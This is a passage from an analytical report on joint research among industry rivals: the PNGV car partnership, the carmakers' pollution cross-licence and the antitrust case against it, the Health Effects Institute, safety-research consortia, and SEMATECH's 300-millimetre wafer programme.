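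The partners agreed to choose their technologies by 1997, show concept cars in 2000 and finish production prototypes by 2004. A concept car shows that the technologies work together, but may be far too expensive to sell. GAO's *Cooperative Research* (2000) describes a production prototype as a car that a company could manufacture economically within three to five years. Even if the partners had met every goal, the car would therefore probably not have gone on sale before 2007.

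The partnership was based on a Declaration of Intent, USCAR's *Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles*, rather than on a law or executive order. The three companies had formed USCAR, the United States Council for Automotive Research, in 1992 for joint pre-competitive work. The declaration gave the goal as "commercially-viable vehicle technology" and compared the results needed with those of the Apollo programme. The companies committed "their best efforts", according to the energy research institute RMI (2017), but did not undertake to sell the car.

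The government hoped to cut oil imports and greenhouse gas emissions, and to find new work for its weapons laboratories after the Cold War. The carmakers were concerned about regulation. Federal rules required each company's new cars to average at least 27.5 mpg, and California had decided that some new cars must produce no emissions. According to the declaration, technical breakthroughs could "make traditional regulatory interventions irrelevant". Robert Chapman, the government's former technical head of PNGV, later wrote that the industry's "primary motivation" was to avoid federal fuel-economy and emission standards. The transport researcher Daniel Sperling quotes Chapman in Access Magazine, in one of Sperling's three critiques of the partnership.

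The three companies had already begun working together on batteries for electric cars through the US Advanced Battery Consortium, another government partnership. A National Research Council committee thought the consortium had made its task harder by treating the electric car purely as a competitor to the petrol car, when it could have set more attainable targets for a car that a household might own alongside a petrol one. Sperling believed PNGV made the same mistake by requiring one car to do everything a family sedan could.

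### Whose money counted

Congress never appropriated money specifically for PNGV. Five agencies counted existing research programmes towards it, and GAO put the total at about $1.25 billion for fiscal years 1995 to 1999, half of it from the Energy Department. GAO had to estimate this from agency budgets, which it did not verify. The National Science Foundation, for example, had no list of relevant grants, so its officials sampled one year's grants, judged how many related to PNGV, and applied the result to all the years.

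GAO then sorted the money by how closely it related to the partnership. Adding up its yearly figures gives:

| Type of federal research, 1995–1999 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Directly relevant, and coordinated with PNGV's technical teams | $688 million | 55 per cent |
| Directly relevant, but not coordinated with them | $37 million | 3 per cent |
| Only indirectly relevant, and not coordinated with them | $519 million | 42 per cent |

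GAO concluded that the headline figure might overstate federal support. The Commerce Department, which led the government's side, replied that all of the research supported the partnership. The carmakers disagreed, telling GAO that they had trouble finding out what Commerce and the National Science Foundation were funding, so they are unlikely to have used much of it.

The companies' contribution is even harder to establish. They reported spending about $980 million in 1999 on research related to PNGV's goals, roughly 5 per cent of their research budgets. Much of this was separate, proprietary work that they did not coordinate with the partnership. GAO found records of about $130 million in industry cost-sharing on Energy Department projects over three years. This averages about $43 million a year, less than a twentieth of what the companies reported for 1999, but GAO did not collect equivalent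 data for the other agencies.

The partners had planned to split the cost roughly equally. By the companies' figures, industry paid far more than half, but only if in-house research they might have done anyway is counted. Sperling noted that PNGV's managers had also included about $250 million of hybrid-vehicle research that Ford and General Motors had been pursuing for years. SEMATECH's accountants, by contrast, could certify how much its members had paid in.

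Critics called the federal spending "corporate welfare", as in Common Dreams' *The Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles Is Corporate Welfare* (2000). In June 2000 the House voted to eliminate the funding, though the final budget restored it. By then the charge was partly out of date. From fiscal 1997 to 1999 the Energy Department's vehicle office paid about $39 million directly to the three carmakers and about $179 million to laboratories. Sperling's *Updating Automotive Research* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2002) put the carmakers' share of PNGV funding at about a third at first and less than 1 per cent by 2001. Most of the early money had gone on to suppliers and other contractors.

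He was more concerned about who decided how to spend it. The agencies had the final say on their own budgets, but industry representatives led seven of the eight technical teams that recommended research.

### The diesel hybrids

PNGV's engineers began by asking where a car's fuel goes. In town, a mid-sized sedan lost 62 per cent of its fuel's energy in the engine and another 17 per cent while idling. Only 13 per cent reached the wheels, and the brakes turned almost half of that into heat. A hybrid, which has both an engine and an electric motor, can reduce some of these losses by switching off the engine at traffic lights and using the motor as a generator during braking to charge a battery. A lighter body reduces the energy needed to move the car.

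In 1997 the partners narrowed their list of technologies. For the 2004 prototypes they favoured light bodies, small diesel engines and a parallel hybrid system, in which the engine and the motor can each drive the wheels. They kept fuel cells, which make electricity from hydrogen without burning it, as a longer-term project. They gave up on flywheels, which store energy in a fast-spinning rotor, because of their cost and the difficulty of containing the fragments if one broke.

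By early 2000 each company had shown a concept car. All three were diesel hybrids, and Toyota and Honda were already selling petrol ones:

| Car | Status in March 2000 | Fuel economy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaimlerChrysler ESX3 | Concept car | 72 mpg | Would cost about $7,500 more than the company's family sedan |
| Ford Prodigy | Concept car | 70 mpg | Missed the mileage target |
| General Motors Precept | Concept car | 80 mpg | Materials too expensive for production |
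| Toyota Prius | On sale in Japan | 66 mpg in Japanese driving | Smaller and more expensive than a mid-sized sedan |
| Honda Insight | On sale in the United States | Up to 70 mpg | Two seats |

The figures for the concept cars come from the companies, with diesel fuel converted to its petrol equivalent. DaimlerChrysler accepted lower mileage to control costs. An earlier version of its car would have cost $15,000 more than the sedan, and the company halved that premium.

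### The clash with emission limits

Diesel engines use less fuel than petrol engines but produce more soot and nitrogen oxides. The partners had planned for the "Tier 2" emission limits that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was considering for 2004. The limits the EPA finalized over the winter of 1999–2000 were much stricter than the companies had expected in 1993.

Meeting the emissions standards with diesel engines was difficult because some ways of reducing nitrogen oxides increase soot. Devices that clean the exhaust also use fuel, and estimates of the penalty ranged from 0.5 to 8 per cent. Sulphur easily damaged some of these devices, yet refiners did not have to supply low-sulphur diesel until June 2006, two years after the prototypes were due. If the carmakers switched to petrol engines, fuel economy could fall by as much as a quarter, from 80 mpg to 60 mpg.

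Sperling gave the carmakers some warning in *Rethinking the Car of the Future* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997). He predicted that they would choose diesel hybrids because the partnership's emission target was too lax, and he expected federal limits to follow California's stricter ones, as they had before.

The government was also partly responsible for the clash, since the EPA was one of PNGV's partners. Officials had to decide whether saving fuel mattered more than reducing soot and nitrogen oxides, and the partnership's steering group, where senior officials and executives met, was an obvious place to discuss the question. The National Research Council raised it in 2000, but a year later the Council knew of no substantive discussion.

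### Seven peer reviews

The Commerce Department asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review PNGV regularly. A standing committee produced seven reports between 1994 and 2001, each covering technical progress and the main barriers to success. The carmakers showed the committee confidential plans, so it could judge their joint work in context but could not publish everything it learned.

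The National Research Council's first report on the programme, *Review of the Research Program of the Partnership for a New Generation* (1994), urged the administration to ask Congress to put the core projects under one committee in each chamber, and to let the programme manager redirect funds. In 2000 the money was still spread across five agencies, each with final authority over its own funds. PNGV's managers did act on other recommendations, and in a statement in The Auto Channel (1998) they credited the council's first three reports with prompting improvements.

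Sperling thought the reviews held managers more accountable than is usual in large government programmes. But he complained that the committee took the 1993 goals as given and measured progress towards them, and that this made the goals look more sensible than they were. The fourth report, for example, endorsed the choice of technologies.

*Review of the Research Program of the Partnership for a New Generation* (2001), the National Research Council committee's last report, did consider the goals. The committee praised the engineering and expected that the prototypes could meet most requirements, including comfort, cargo space and safety, but it concluded that "the combination of 80 mpg and affordability appears out of reach". Nearly every part cost too much. Fuel-cell systems cost about six times the 2004 target, and the batteries in Japanese hybrids cost at least five times what PNGV had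 allowed for its own batteries.

The committee added that no reasonable amount of money would ensure success, and that this "has been clear for some time". If so, leaving the goals alone in earlier reviews was a serious mistake, because the partners could have revised them before committing to diesel. The committee now recommended revising them. It also noted that vans, pickups and sport utility vehicles had grown to 46 per cent of new sales, so a programme built around the family sedan left much of the problem unaddressed.

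### Why the hybrids on sale were Japanese

None of the three carmakers sold a car that met the target. They told GAO in 2000 that there was no adequate market for one, because petrol was cheap and buyers wanted larger vehicles. A calculation of the ESX3's fuel savings supports them. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year uses 451 gallons at 26.6 mpg and 167 gallons at the ESX3's 72 mpg. At $1.50 a gallon, the ESX3 would save about $427 a year, so its owner would need more than 17 years to recover the extra $7,500.

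Toyota began selling the Prius in Japan in December 1997 and in the United States in the summer of 2000, for just over $20,000. Honda charged about $19,000 for the Insight. Both companies heavily subsidised their cars, according to the Congressional Research Service, and neither car met PNGV's standards for space and comfort. Toyota and Honda could start with a small car and lose money on it, whereas PNGV's target required a single car to be roomy, affordable and capable of 80 mpg.

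The American companies may have given up too easily on a smaller market. The Insight cost about $7,000 more than a comparable Honda Civic, close to the ESX3's premium, and Honda still expected to sell all the Insights it made for 2001 and 2002. Sperling argued that new technologies nearly always start in expensive products that a minority of buyers choose, and that insisting on a mainstream price discouraged the companies from starting that way.

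Toyota and Honda were not in PNGV because its industry partners were the three members of USCAR. The exclusion made political sense in 1993, since the partnership's first goal was American competitiveness, but it made less sense after Chrysler merged with the German company Daimler-Benz in 1998 and the combined company stayed in the partnership. By 2000 General Motors was also working with Toyota on fuel cells outside PNGV.

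Sperling later suggested that PNGV's greatest effect had been on the companies it left out. He described a "boomerang effect" in which European and Japanese carmakers saw the partnership as a threat and invested more in new engines, and the American companies then had to respond.

PNGV could have prompted Toyota's hybrid work, since the Prius first went on sale four years after the program was announced. But Sperling relies on what unnamed executives conceded, and he does not compare Toyota's or Honda's spending before and after 1993. In his 1997 article, he attributed similar foreign projects to growing concern about air quality and greenhouse gases, without mentioning PNGV as a cause. By then, Toyota and several other foreign companies already had hybrid prototypes close to production.

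The second half of the claim is a little stronger. Ford and General Motors announced hybrid SUVs in 2000, after the Prius had shown that a company could mass-produce a hybrid. If the first half is also right, PNGV helped produce hybrids by frightening companies outside the partnership, and a government could not rely on that happening again.

### Sperling's criticism and the defenders' reply

Sperling mainly criticized PNGV for trying to develop long-term technologies on a short schedule. The deadlines pushed the partners towards hybrids, which were already close to market, and rivals are least willing to share research on products they may soon sell. Within a few years of 1993, hybrids had become important to the companies' business plans and the research was no longer pre-competitive, so the companies put up "firewalls" between their work for PNGV and their own product development.

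He also doubted that the carmakers were the right companies to lead. Their combined research budget in 1996 was $17.3 billion, about 200 times what they received from PNGV, so the public money could not change their plans much. They also had reason to hold back, because regulators might require any improvement a company showed to be possible. In 1990 Roger Smith, then head of General Motors, presented an electric prototype and asked, "You guys aren't going to make us build that car, are you?"

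Sperling wanted the government to fund small technology companies, universities and independent laboratories directly. The partnership partly adopted this approach in its fuel-cell work. The Energy Department had given contracts to each of the three carmakers, but subcontractors did nearly all the research, and the extra layer of management used up much of the money. The department and the carmakers agreed to let fuel-cell developers bid directly when the contracts expired in 1997.

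PNGV's defenders replied that the program had never promised to put a car on sale. The Commerce Department told GAO that the goal was a prototype, and that the companies would decide whether to sell it when a market developed. The partners had met their deadlines for 1997 and 2000. Some lightweight materials had reached ordinary vehicles, including a composite bed on General Motors' 2001 Silverado pickup, though GAO did not examine whether federal research was responsible.

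The National Research Council was most impressed by the companies' plans for hybrid trucks. Cutting a 15 mpg truck's fuel use by 20 per cent saves 160 gallons over 12,000 miles, twice as much as the same percentage cut for a 30 mpg car. The truck plans could reduce oil consumption more than a few thousand 80 mpg sedans would. But the plans are hard to credit to PNGV alone, since Toyota was already selling a hybrid when the companies announced them.

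The council also believed that PNGV had led the companies to do substantial research of their own, and the companies told GAO that it had accelerated their work. If so, PNGV added to the research they would have done anyway, but neither the council nor GAO had an estimate of what the companies would have spent without the partnership.

*A Vehicle for Change PNGV* (Trinkle, 2009) found that technical accomplishments were limited but that relations between the government and the industry had improved. Better relations were one of the original aims, so this counts in PNGV's favour, but the improvement is worth less to the public if it happened because the government demanded less. Environmental groups accused the carmakers of using PNGV to forestall higher fuel-economy standards, and the standard for cars was still 27.5 mpg in 2003. However, the Congress elected in 1994 had little interest in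 new regulation, so the standard might not have risen even without PNGV.

### FreedomCAR

In January 2002 the Bush administration replaced PNGV with FreedomCAR, a partnership with the same three companies that focused on hydrogen fuel cells. The Energy Department took over the lead from the Commerce Department, proposed performance targets for components, and dropped the production prototypes planned for 2004.

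The National Research Council's final review had given a good reason for dropping production prototypes. The committee considered them unsuitable for joint research because such a car was "too intimately tied to the proprietary aspects of each company's core business". Fuel cell components were further from the market, so the companies had less to hide from one another.

FreedomCAR kept PNGV's structure and management team, and the administration's first budget request left overall funding much the same. Fuel cells' share of the Energy Department's PNGV money had already grown from about 15 per cent in the mid-1990s to about 30 per cent in 2001. Sperling welcomed the longer time horizon but calculated that fuel cells could not noticeably reduce fuel consumption before 2015 at the earliest. He warned that without stricter standards in the meantime, the programme would look like a way of avoiding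 them. According to the National Research Council, the collaboration continued from 2011 as a partnership called U.S. DRIVE.

### Whether the carmakers defected

No carmaker left PNGV. All three told GAO that they expected to have production prototypes ready by 2004, but the government cancelled that deadline before it arrived. The carmakers had agreed to develop a car they could sell, so they did not breach the terms by declining to sell one.

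It is harder to say whether the companies withheld knowledge. They kept more of their hybrid research to themselves as it approached the market, and Sperling thought only a few senior executives knew how much passed through the firewalls. But the partners had agreed that each company would design its own car, and the programme did not require them to share proprietary work with one another. The companies also complained to GAO that they could not see all of the EPA's research for PNGV and that the agency frequently disregarded their guidance.

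PNGV's weakness therefore lay more in what the agreement required than in how the companies carried it out. Its founders recognised that the new cars would have to sell in large numbers to reduce oil use much, but they asked the companies only for prototypes. Petrol was cheap, so buyers had little reason to want the cars, and the fuel-economy standard did little to encourage the companies to produce them.

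## Rivals' joint research on safety and pollution, 1953 to the present

SEMATECH's members benefited directly from the research they paid for, because better machines lowered their costs. But when carmakers study exhaust fumes, most of the benefit goes to people who breathe the air, whichever company made their cars. PNGV's members had a milder version of this problem, and AI developers would have it too in any safety research that mainly protects people other than their customers.

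Early exhaust controls cost American buyers up to $50 a car, according to Time's January 1969 report *Autos*. If three million cars pollute a city's air equally, a driver who pays $50 for a device removes one three-millionth of the pollution, too little for anyone to notice. The device is worth the money only if most other drivers have one too. Carmakers therefore had little hope of selling clean exhaust as a feature.

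Joint research spreads the cost of this kind of work, but it also gives rivals a chance to agree on how slowly to go.

### The carmakers' cross-licence

In the early 1950s researchers identified cars as a main cause of the smog in Los Angeles. American carmakers began joint work on exhaust in 1953 through their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. On 1 July 1955 they signed a cross-licence that let each company use the others' patents on pollution-control devices without paying royalties. They also agreed to exchange all their technical data on these devices.

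Under the cross-licence, no carmaker could charge its rivals for a device that the law might one day require, and the best design could go into every car. But a company no longer gained much by finding that design first. According to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), a decision by the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, the companies then agreed not to publish their results or offer a finished device to the public unless all of them consented. The court saw nothing illegal in the cross-licence itself.

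The most detailed account of how this worked is a confidential memo by Justice Department lawyers, reprinted in the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). It summarises evidence the lawyers had put before a grand jury. A congressman made the memo public in May 1971. According to Care for Crash Victims, which indexes documents on the case, it recommended criminal prosecution. The memo gives only the lawyers' side, and the carmakers never answered it at a trial.

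About a quarter of a car's pollution escaped from the crankcase, the housing around the crankshaft. In 1959 General Motors discovered that a simple valve would stop most of this. Some vehicles had used the valve since before the Second World War to keep mud out of the engine. The cross-licence did not cover crankcases, so General Motors could have gained an advantage by fitting the valve to its own cars. Instead the companies extended the cross-licence and agreed to fit the valve to all 1961 models sold in California. Engineers at General Motors and Ford wrote that their companies could supply it nationwide on 1962 models, but the industry waited until 1963.

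The companies also tried to stop one another from taking credit. When Ford publicised an experimental exhaust device in 1957, a Chrysler engineer complained that Ford had more or less broken a promise. A 1958 committee report advised that no company should expect to gain an advantage "by being the first, or claiming to be the first" to offer such a device.

The arrangement came under strain in 1964. California law would require exhaust controls on new cars once the state had approved two devices. In March the association announced that its members aimed to meet the state's limits with their 1967 models. Chrysler was already delivering cleaner cars to Los Angeles County, which had decided to buy from Chrysler wherever possible. Ford's president complained in a handwritten note that Chrysler was "playing us as suckers". Ford was preparing controls for 1966, while an internal document recommended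 that 1967 "remain our public posture". In June the state approved four devices from companies outside the car industry. In August the carmakers announced that they would fit their own systems to 1966 models.

Donald Diggs of the chemical company Du Pont, who dealt with the carmakers, thought their only incentive was to "just barely solve the problem at the minimum cost". A company that spent heavily on research might find that a rival had met the same rule with something cheaper and less effective. A Ford engineer told an outside inventor that if General Motors and Chrysler did not control their exhaust, Ford could do nothing and still be competitive.

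These remarks suggest that each carmaker had reason to wait even without an agreement. The agreement reassured each company that the others would wait too. John Caplan, who ran fuels research at General Motors, later reviewed a chapter on pollution by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Caplan thought the industry could easily refute the charge that it had done too little research, but he found it harder to answer the charge that companies used the results only under legal and public pressure.

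### What the government alleged and what it never proved

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the association and the four largest American carmakers: General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. The department alleged that they had conspired to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on them from outsiders. The alleged conspiracy began in 1953 and lasted 16 years, according to The Pop History Dig. The companies denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler said the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution.

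The federal government and the carmakers settled after eight months of negotiation (*United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, C.D. Cal. 1970). Many states and cities objected because they wanted a trial, or at least an admission of liability that they could use to claim triple damages. The carmakers refused to sign any settlement that admitted liability, and in October 1969 the court approved a consent decree, a binding settlement, without an admission.

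The government therefore never proved that the conspiracy existed. The grand jury had sat for 18 months without indicting anyone, and no court heard testimony or made findings on the facts. The Justice Department's lawyers also concluded in their memo that they could not show the alleged boycott of outside inventors, partly because the carmakers' own systems worked at least as well as the four devices that California had approved.

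States and cities sued separately, asking the court to make the companies add pollution controls to cars they had already sold. The plaintiffs claimed, for example, that crankcase valves had reached California at least a year late and the rest of the country at least three years late, but they conceded that their case did not depend on proving any specific delay. In 1973 the judge assumed for the sake of argument that the companies had made some agreement to delay, and still dismissed 34 cases. Although he called the companies' joint efforts "less than spectacular", he ruled that antitrust law existed to protect competition and could not be used to clean the air.

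The decree covered much more than agreements to delay. It prohibited the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to a summary published with the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1981). So Chrysler had some reason to fear that the case would discourage useful cooperation. In August 1981 the government and the companies agreed to relax the decree, but the court cancelled the change that November because the Justice Department had skipped the required public procedure.

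The *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California distinguished more clearly between prohibited and permitted cooperation. It still barred the companies from agreeing to delay devices or to restrain one another's decisions about when to install them, but it let them do otherwise lawful research together. If they agreed to restrict publicity about their research, they had to send the government a copy of the agreement. They also had to license the patents covered by the old cross-licence royalty-free to anyone who asked. The judgment expired after five years.

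European carmakers later made a similar agreement, and this time the companies admitted it. Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen held regular technical meetings on a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting urea. For more than five years, they used these meetings to avoid competing on cleaning exhaust beyond what the law required, as Autovista24's *Emissions-cartel manufacturers fined by European Commission* (2021) reports. The European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The law firm Ashurst notes in *The car emission cleaning cartel* that the Commission had never before treated an agreement to limit technical development as a cartel.

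### The Health Effects Institute

In 1977 an American law required vehicle companies to test how emissions affected health. The companies and the EPA were on poor terms, and each side produced research to defend its position. The Health Effects Institute's *Building Trusted Science To Inform Often Controversial Decisions* calls the result "dueling, defensive science". In 1978 and 1979 the head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives looked for a way to produce research that both sides would trust. They launched the institute in 1980 as an independent non-profit.

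The Health Effects Institute receives half its core funding from the EPA and half from the vehicle industry, according to Heierbacher's *Health Effects Institute (United States)* (2010). The EPA contributed $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to its *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). A review of the institute's credibility and costs, requested by Congress, counted 24 contributing manufacturers.

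That review, GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), also looked at whether the institute had reduced disputes between the agency and the industry over technical evidence.

To protect its research, the institute relies more on keeping both sponsors out of scientific decisions than on equal funding, because either sponsor could threaten to withdraw half the money. It has an independent board and two committees of scientists. The Research Committee chooses and oversees studies. The Review Committee, which has no part in that work, assesses the finished studies and publishes its comments alongside the results. The institute's charter, quoted on EPA's grant page, requires it to provide results "to the public and interested governmental agencies", so a sponsor cannot suppress a study it dislikes.

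The best-known test of this arrangement concerned the Harvard Six Cities Study, which followed more than 8,000 people for 14 to 16 years. Down To Earth's *Drive against diesel* reports that death rates were 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. In 1997 the EPA relied on this study and a larger one by the American Cancer Society when it set new limits on fine particles. Industry groups demanded the underlying data, but the Harvard researchers had promised to keep participants' records confidential.

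Harvard gave the data to the Health Effects Institute, which chose an outside team to reanalyse both studies. The team checked the records, repeated the original calculations and tried other statistical methods. Its report, published in 2000, largely confirmed the original findings, though it found that the risk varied with people's education. The EPA had already set its limits by then, but the reanalysis showed that the central result did not depend on an error by the Harvard team. Critics could not easily dismiss the reanalysis as the EPA's work, because the industry had paid half the institute's core costs.

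The carmakers did not have to share secrets for this research, because scientists can study exhaust and death rates without seeing how a company designs its engines. In this respect the institute resembles the Semiconductor Research Corporation, which paid universities to do research for chip makers. The arrangement would be harder to copy where outside researchers need access to a company's unreleased products.

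### Crash warnings

Ford and General Motors formed the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership in 1995 to speed up the introduction of crash-avoidance technology (Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, 2005). They worked with the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The partnership concentrated on what all carmakers would need to know before they could sell such systems, including how to test them.

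One early subject was forward collision warning, which alerts a driver who is about to hit the car ahead. If a car is travelling at 30 metres a second (67 mph) towards a stationary one and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car covers 45 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 5 metres per second squared then takes another 90 metres, so the warning must come at least 135 metres away. A much earlier warning would sound when there was no danger, and drivers might learn to ignore it. The Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership (1999) published studies of how drivers responded, requirements for the timing of alerts and methods for testing the systems. Companies could agree on these while competing on the sensors and software.

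The Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership says it began a 42-month programme of three projects in April 2001, with a total budget of $20,960,846. The government paid 65 per cent, or about $13.6 million, and the participants paid the remaining $7.3 million. DaimlerChrysler, Nissan, Toyota and a digital map company had joined by then, and BMW and Volkswagen joined within two years. Each project had a different group of participants and, as at MCC, a company could choose which projects to pay for.

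The U.S. Department of Transportation expected the research to be five to ten years from use, which avoided PNGV's problem of asking rivals to share work on a car they might soon sell. The department also opened membership to any established carmaker willing to contribute substantial funds, which admitted the Japanese companies that PNGV had left out.

Later projects developed radio systems that let cars exchange warnings with one another and with equipment beside the road. Carmakers have a stronger private reason to cooperate on these systems, because a car can receive warnings only from others that use the same signals. The Department of Transportation planned to give the partnership about $45 million over five years for the roadside work, according to Gardner Business Media's *DOT Plans $45 Million Grant for Vehicle-to-Infrastructure Research*.

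The partnership took about four years to produce its collision-warning report, and NHTSA published a series of further studies from the later programme. The report and studies are useful, but they do not show how many crashes the research prevented or whether carmakers would have introduced warnings later without it.

### Alcohol detection

In February 2008 NHTSA and a group of carmakers began the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS), a programme to develop a sensor that would stop a drunk driver from starting a car. The group's members made about 99 per cent of the light vehicles sold in the United States, according to DADSS. If only one carmaker fitted the sensor, it might lose customers who found the device intrusive, while many of the people saved would be in other cars or on foot.

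The Transportation Research Board's *Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS)* lists $5 million in funding for the first agreement. Monk (2012), in *Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS)*, describes a five-year, two-phase plan in which engineers would first build prototypes to prove that the idea worked, then install improved versions in a research vehicle. Carmakers and the companies developing the sensors also contributed money. According to NHTSA, the programme spent about $2.64 million in fiscal 2013 before a new agreement took effect.

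The partners then extended the programme for five years. They were still refining the technology in January 2020, 12 years after they started, according to *Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS)* (2020). This is difficult because the sensor has to be fast and extremely accurate. If a sober driver starts a car 1,000 times a year, a sensor that wrongly blocks one start in 1,000 will strand that driver about once a year. With millions of cars on the road, even a much lower error rate would cause many complaints.

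The programme also had no deadline for putting a sensor on sale. NHTSA's *Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety* describes the aim from the beginning as a "voluntary, non-regulatory countermeasure". In 2021, however, Congress directed NHTSA to set a standard for technology that prevents drunk driving, with a final rule due in November 2024. NHTSA missed that date. The technical difficulty could explain much of the programme's slow progress, which is therefore weak evidence that the carmakers were stalling.

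### Pooled tests for kidney damage

Drug companies had a stronger private interest in joint safety research. Toxicity in animals accounts for more than 30 per cent of the candidate drugs that companies abandon, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Accelerating the Development of Biomarkers for Drug Safety* (2009). Yet only 40 to 60 per cent of harmful effects in animals predict harm in people. A company may therefore drop a useful drug because it damaged rats' kidneys, even though it might not damage a patient's.

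The standard blood tests were poor at detecting early kidney damage. With more sensitive tests, doctors could monitor patients and stop a drug at the first sign of harm. But a company could not rely on a new test until regulators accepted the test's results, and regulators wanted evidence from more than one company's drugs.

Drug companies joined the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium in 2006, which let them assemble that evidence together. The Critical Path Institute, a non-profit, ran the consortium, and regulators advised on the research. Merck and Novartis identified and tested new markers of kidney damage, then shared their findings with the other members, according to Technology Networks' *FDA, European Medicines Agency to Consider Additional Test Results*. The markers are proteins that appear in urine. Sharing a test for kidney damage did not reveal how a company made its drugs,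 so the companies could keep competing on them.

In 2008 American and European regulators accepted seven of the markers for use in animal studies, after the consortium submitted its pooled data to both in a single application. PharmaTimes' *EMEA, FDA jointly qualify renal biomarkers* (2008) describes this as the agencies' first such joint decision. The consortium then published its evidence in ten scientific papers, according to the Critical Path Institute (2010).

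*Renal biomarker qualification submission* (2010) describes a pilot process that approved the markers only "for limited use". The FDA, the American drug regulator, says that in July 2015 the consortium and a partner organisation submitted data on a panel of six markers for use in people. The FDA accepted the panel for early clinical trials in 2018, ten years after it had accepted the first markers for animal studies. Even with willing companies and regulators, showing that a safety test worked well enough for wider use took a long time.

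### Payment, publication, departures and regulators

| Joint work | Who paid | Who controlled publication | Who left | Was a regulator waiting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmakers' cross-licence | The companies | The companies, each with a veto | Nobody, though Chrysler nearly broke ranks in 1964 | Yes, California |
| Health Effects Institute | EPA and vehicle makers, half each | The institute | Neither group of sponsors | Yes, EPA |
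| Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership | Government 65 per cent, participants 35 per cent in 2001 | The partners, with reports published by NHTSA | Participants varied by project | NHTSA could use the tests, but no rule depended on them |
| Alcohol detection | NHTSA, carmakers and sensor developers | The partners, with progress reports from NHTSA | No major walkout | Not until 2021 |
| Predictive Safety Testing Consortium | Drug companies supplied research and data, and public money supported the institute that ran it | The consortium | No major walkout | Yes, in the United States, Europe and Japan |

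The public paid at least half the cost of the Health Effects Institute and the 2001 crash-avoidance programme, as the theory of spillovers would suggest. But the sums were small. The crash-avoidance programme cost about $6 million a year, compared with $200 million for SEMATECH.

Control over publication mattered most where the findings could embarrass a company. In the 1960s the carmakers were slow to give California a joint report on fuel evaporation, which showed that some cars lost over 3,000 per cent more fuel this way than others. The government's expert suspected that they wanted time to fix the worst cars. The Health Effects Institute's sponsors, by contrast, could not veto publication of its findings.

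None of the later bodies had a walkout like SEMATECH's in 1992. Companies in the crash-avoidance partnership could choose their projects, so they had less reason to leave altogether. In the carmakers' case, the public would probably have gained if a company had left. If Chrysler had sold its cleaner cars throughout California as soon as it could, Ford and General Motors would have found it harder to wait.

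The drug companies wanted regulators to accept their tests because this could save a promising drug, while the carmakers had reason to delay a successful device because they expected it to bring a new requirement and higher costs. California let outside inventors submit devices, and once it had approved them, the carmakers could no longer hold back the requirement by withholding their own.

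## SEMATECH after its subsidy, and the successor that lost its funding, 1996–2026

SEMATECH could recruit foreign companies once its federal grant was due to end, and it gained its first foreign partners because of a change in the size of silicon wafers. In 1997 and 1998 its budget was about $160 million a year, all from member companies, compared with $200 million in the best years of the subsidy. These figures come from Ham, Linden and Appleyard's *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (1998), which studies how chip makers prepared for the new wafer size.

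### The 300-millimetre wafer project

In the mid-1990s chip makers were planning to move from wafers 200 millimetres across to 300-millimetre ones. The larger wafer has 2.25 times the area, so a factory can make more than twice as many chips from each one. But suppliers had to redesign most of their machines, at a likely cost of more than $10 billion. The equivalent work for 200-millimetre wafers had cost roughly $1 billion.

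Intel had led one earlier change of wafer size, and IBM had led the next. Each time, the leader bought the test wafers, subsidised the suppliers and promised to buy the finished machines. Both companies told Ham and colleagues that the cost had outweighed the benefit of getting the machines first. Intel, for example, took two years longer than it expected to reach full production. Another change was expected to cost much more, so no company wanted to lead it.

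In late 1995 SEMATECH set up the International 300mm Initiative (I300I). Its 13 members were six American companies, three European, three South Korean and one Taiwanese. Early plans had included budgets of up to $100 million a year, but the companies settled on $26 million for the first 18 months, about $2 million each. I300I tested suppliers' machines and reported how well they worked, but did not pay to develop them. Japan's ten largest chip makers formed their own consortium, Selete, which spent more than twice as much a year and helped suppliers improve their machines.

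The two groups agreed on common standards before anyone built a factory. Suppliers had faced ten different systems for carrying 200-millimetre wafers around a plant, and now had to support only two. This saving required rivals to cooperate, because no single customer could have imposed a standard on the others.

The shared timetable caused more trouble. Chip makers found ways to fit more chips onto the old wafers, and demand slumped in 1997. The industry had expected seven pilot lines for the new wafers in 1998, but none were running that year. Suppliers that kept to the schedule had spent $25 million or more on each machine, about as much as I300I's members together paid in a year, and could not expect significant sales until at least 2002. Suppliers that had ignored the schedule were better off. Ham and colleagues concluded that an industry-wide plan can increase risk because everyone makes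 the same bet.

Samsung and LG left I300I at the end of 1997. Samsung had also joined Selete's programme that year and stayed in it, so it could leave I300I and still take part in similar work.

### International SEMATECH and the move to Albany

In 1998 SEMATECH expanded its foreign partnerships by creating a subsidiary, International SEMATECH. Ham and colleagues list ten American members and five foreign ones: Hyundai, Philips, Siemens, STMicroelectronics and TSMC. The members worked together on wafers, lithography, manufacturing methods and environmental and safety standards.

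The old subsidy still affected what members could share. Officials in Washington worried that foreign companies would benefit from research that American taxpayers had helped fund. Foreign members therefore needed written permission to use unpublished data from the years of federal support, and had no guaranteed right to license SEMATECH's patents. No Japanese company joined. Given SEMATECH's original purpose, admitting one might have been politically impossible.

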